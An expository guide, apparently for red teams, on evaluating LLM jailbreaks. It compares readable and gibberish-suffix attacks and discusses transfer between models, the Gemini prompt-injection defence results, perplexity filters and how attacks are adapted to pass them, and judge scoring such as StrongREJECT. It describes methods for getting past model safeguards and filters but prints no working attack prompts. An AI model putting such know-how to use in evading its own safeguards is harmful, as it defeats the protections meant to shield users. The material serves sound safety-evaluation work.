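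A novice may also fail to make full use of a good answer. In the biology study, people with access to language models did better than people without access, but on several tests they did worse than the models alone.

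## How should a red team use readable and unreadable attacks?

Most red teams should use both readable and unreadable attacks, but what they do with them depends on what their client wants to know.

| What the client wants to know | Attacks to use | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is the worst case? | Any kind, built directly against this model with full knowledge of its defences | The best attack found |
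| What can an outsider without access do? | Public prompts, attacks built on similar open models, and attacks adapted by hand | Success against the whole system, filters included, within a realistic number of tries |
| Does a fix also stop new attacks? | New attacks of both kinds, built against the fixed model | Success before and after the fix, separately for each kind |

Transfer matters mainly when the client is worried about outsiders. A red team looking for the worst case can attack the target directly, so it doesn't need a source model. To imitate an outsider, it should build attacks on open models that resemble the target, since similarity between models helps predict transfer.

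### Why resisting old prompts isn't enough

The easiest test is to send a model a fixed set of known attacks and count how many work. If they all fail, the red team has learned only that those prompts don't work on that model. The prompts may have overfitted to the models they were developed on.

Testing only transferred suffixes would have made Llama2-7B and Gemma-7B look much safer than they were. None of the suffixes that Meade and colleagues transferred from Vicuna and Guanaco worked on Llama2-7B, and Gemma-7B also resisted every transferred suffix. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) attacked both models directly in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, building a new attack for each of 300 requests. GCG succeeded on 36% of the requests with Llama2-7B and 14% with Gemma-7B. A random search that adds a garbled suffix to a handwritten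 template succeeded on 82% and 46%. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the comparison is rough.

A fixed set of attacks is especially misleading after a defense is added. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions hidden in emails and other retrieved material. In a set of 1,799 prompts, attacks built against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team then built new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. Two of its methods, TAP and actor-critic, write in ordinary language, while beam search adds a string of random tokens. The table shows how often (%) the best attack of each kind made Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 leak a passport number.

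| Attack | Readable? | Through email | Through a calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Yes | 99.8 → 53.6 | 100 → 94.6 |
| Actor-critic | Yes | 66.2 → 40.8 | 96.8 → 59.6 |
| Beam search | No | 74.8 → 4.2 | 98.6 → 0 |

The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Resistance to gibberish carried over to the calendar, but resistance to TAP mostly didn't. A red team that tested only gibberish would have concluded that the fix was nearly complete. Shi and colleagues suspect that readable attacks lost less of their effectiveness because Gemini 2.5 is also more capable, and models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. They used the same three attack methods in training and testing, so a new method might succeed even more often.

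The zero for beam search could also mean that the search missed a working string. In an earlier experiment, the team tested three attacks on eight defences for Gemini 2.0. In eight of the 24 combinations, attacks built with the defence in place did worse than attacks built without it, perhaps because the defence made it hard to tell which changes were helping. Old and transferred prompts are therefore worth running as a check. If they beat the tailored attack, the red team needs a better search before it can conclude anything about the model.

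*The Attacker Moves Second* shows that the problem is widespread. It tailored an attack to each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The defences included extra instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, and separate detectors. Two of the defences that add instructions had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but a search tailored to them succeeded over 95% of the time.

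The study also included a contest with more than 500 people. In the scenarios where both people and the automated search attacked, the search succeeded 69% of the time, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Comparing hundreds of people with one program isn't fair, but a red team that relied on the program alone would have missed real weaknesses. Even using both can't prove that a defence is robust, because it can only show that the attacks they tried failed.

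Language models wrote many of the readable attacks in these studies automatically, so readability no longer shows that a person wrote an attack. In one case, a model proposed prompts and learned from the score each received.

### What a perplexity filter does to a test

Many systems screen prompts before the model receives them. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), perplexity filters caught every gibberish prompt that an optimiser produced, but they also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. These filters don't work against fluent text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that a perplexity detector, tested at five thresholds, flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent attacks, 346 of which were successful.

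If a red team tests a system with such a filter, the success rate it measures is a product:

$$\text{measured success} = \text{share that pass the filter} \times \text{success among those that pass}$$

Suppose that 10% of garbled prompts pass and 40% of those succeed, while 98% of readable prompts pass and 20% of those succeed. The measured rates are 4% and about 20%. Readable attacks seem to transfer five times as well, although the model itself is twice as vulnerable to the gibberish that reaches it. (The few garbled prompts that pass may also be unusual, so their success rate might not hold for the rest.)

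Meade and colleagues put little weight on their own GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results for a similar reason. They didn't know what filters OpenAI used or whether it had patched the models against these suffixes. The same doubt applies to other comparisons of readable and garbled attacks on commercial models. Filtering can also bias a comparison against readable attacks, as when Azure's content filter blocked more of AutoDAN's readable prompts than of GCG's gibberish.

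The measured rate is the right one if the client wants to know what outsiders can do to the finished product. To learn about the model itself, the red team should test it without the filter, or at least record which prompts the filter blocked.

The red team should also let attackers adapt to the filter. Boreiko and colleagues built a filter from counts of how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a huge collection of text. It blocks a prompt if any stretch of eight tokens is too improbable, and lets 99.9% of ordinary text through. The filter cut the success rates of the two garbled attacks to about zero. The researchers then changed every attack to consider only prompts that would pass. The table gives average success rates (%) over ten models, each attacked directly.

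| Attack | Designed to be readable? | No filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with a template | Only the template | 89 | 82 |
| GCG | No | 28 | 24 |
| Genetic AutoDAN | Yes | 22 | 19 |
| PAIR | Yes | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | Yes | 10 | 10 |

Without adaptation, the readable attacks would have easily beaten the garbled ones under the filter, but after adaptation both garbled attacks beat all three readable ones. They did so without becoming readable, because a filter this lenient lets some unusual text through. A stricter filter, which blocks 5% of ordinary text, held the random search to about 25% success on Llama2-7B. Boreiko and colleagues also tried the adapted attacks on other models, and success stayed high on most of them however strict the filter was. Making gibberish more like ordinary text evidently did little harm to its transfer.

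Filters can distort tests of other attacks too. This filter rejected 0.3% of a set of harmful requests in English, 69% of the same requests in Finnish and none in Chinese. A red team that tested translated attacks behind it would partly measure how the filter handles each language.

### How the scoring can pick the winner

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of scoring attacks: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model applying the published StrongREJECT criteria. The study used 50 requests on each of three open models. The table gives average success rates (%) for some of the attacks, calculated from the published results.

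| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96 | 63 | 3 |
| GCG (unreadable) | 66 | 21 | 27 |
| PAP (readable persuasion) | 62 | 7 | 53 |
| Request alone | 13 | 1 | 8 |

GCG and PAP are roughly level by the refusal-phrase count, but GCG is three times as successful as PAP according to the classifier, and PAP is twice as successful as GCG by the StrongREJECT criteria. This one experiment could therefore be used to argue for either kind of attack. The comparison is unfair because PAP had five tries per request and GCG had one, and the model that applied the StrongREJECT criteria had also written PAP's prompts. But those differences were the same in every column, so they can't explain why the order changes.

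A judge that checks only for refusals can count a failed attack as a success, as the translation attack shows. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 were merely translations of the request back into English.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed the criteria to measure how much an answer would help an attacker. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

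$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness gets 0.75 and 0.25, so its score is 0.5. A vague, incoherent answer scores close to zero even though the model didn't refuse.

To check the criteria, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers to 17 kinds of jailbreak. On a scale from 0 to 1, counting refusal phrases overestimated the human score by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overestimated it by 0.01. When the jailbreaks were ranked by how well they worked on GPT-3.5, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.85 for StrongREJECT and −0.39 for refusal phrases. A red team that selected attacks by counting refusal phrases would therefore have tended to choose some of the worst. Souly and colleagues attribute this to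 what others later called the jailbreak tax, which tended to be highest for the jailbreaks that best suppressed refusals.

Even a good judge can favour one kind of attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

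$$m = t\alpha + f(1 - \alpha)$$

Suppose a readable and a garbled attack both truly succeed 30% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes of each. If it also counts 5% of the readable attack's failures and 20% of the garbled attack's failures as successes, the measured success rates are 30.5% and 41%. Chouldechova and colleagues think a judge could make more of these errors on garbled attacks because gibberish may confuse a model into producing nonsense that the judge mistakes for a harmful answer. Readable prompts carry a different risk, since they can subtly change a harmful request into a harmless one, and the judge may still count the answer as a success.

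A red team should therefore have people label a sample of answers for each kind of attack, and estimate $t$ and $f$ separately. It can then correct the measured rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{m - f}{t - f}$$

Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 answers by hand and found that Llama-Guard-7B missed 52% of the successful jailbreaks, compared with 18% for the judge they used. Meade and colleagues used Llama-Guard, so they may have underestimated how well their suffixes transferred. But a judge that misses half of the successes is unlikely to turn a high success rate into zero.

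Meade and colleagues also scored only one answer per prompt and cut it off at 64 tokens. The ten answers that Angell and colleagues collected for each prompt show that a single answer can mislead. A red team should try the bare request as many times as the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues sent unchanged requests to Llama-2-7B 100 times each, half of them got at least one answer that met the StrongREJECT criteria.

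### A fair comparison

To test whether readability itself helps attacks transfer, a red team has to separate its effect from the effect of optimisation, which is the search for wording that works on the source models. This requires four kinds of added text.

| | Optimised | Not optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Suffix from a search that rewards fluent text | Handwritten text, such as a story |
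| Unreadable | Suffix from the same search without that reward | The same handwritten text with its words shuffled |

The request should stay in plain English so that the target can understand it. All four kinds should have the same length and number of tries, and the same judge should score them. Both searches should use the same source models and computing budget, and the red team should repeat each with several random seeds. The team should choose prompts without looking at the targets, then report the results for each target separately.

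In an invented example, a team starts with a loose comparison: ten readable suffixes of 60 tokens succeed on 48% of requests, and one garbled suffix of 20 tokens succeeds on 12%. Readability seems to add 36 percentage points. The team then repeats the test with three tries and 40-token suffixes for both kinds.

| | Optimised | Not optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 30% | 11% |
| Unreadable | 29% | 10% |

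Readability now adds one point in each column, and optimisation adds 19 in each row. The original advantage came from the extra tries and length.

The matched test could also have come out like this:

| | Optimised | Not optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 40% | 24% |
| Unreadable | 18% | 6% |

Here readability adds 22 points to optimised text and 18 points to handwritten text, so the advantage survives the matching. The team still has to look at the individual targets. The same averages for optimised text, 40% and 18%, could come from either of these patterns:

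| | Target A | Target B | Target C | Target D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1, readable | 52% | 44% | 36% | 28% |
| Pattern 1, unreadable | 28% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| Pattern 2, readable | 85% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Pattern 2, unreadable | 0% | 24% | 24% | 24% |

In pattern 1, readable text beats unreadable text by at least 20 points on every target. In pattern 2, nearly all of its advantage comes from target A, which might have a perplexity filter. If the gap on A closes when the team removes the filter, readability helped the attacks get past the filter but didn't make them work better on the models.

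The results also vary with the random seed. Suppose five runs of the readable search average 45%, 41%, 40%, 38% and 36% across the targets, and five runs of the unreadable search average 60%, 20%, 5%, 3% and 2%. The overall averages are again 40% and 18%, but the 22-point difference is only about twice its standard error, so the team should do more runs before relying on it.

If the pattern holds, the better attack depends on what the client wants to know. An outsider who can run only one search and can't test the result should choose readable text, because four of the five garbled suffixes did worse than every readable one. An attacker who can run five searches and try each result on the targets would do better with garbled text, where the best result was 60%, against 45% for readable text. A red team that reports the 60% as its worst case should first repeat the test on new requests, because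 the best of five results is probably partly luck.
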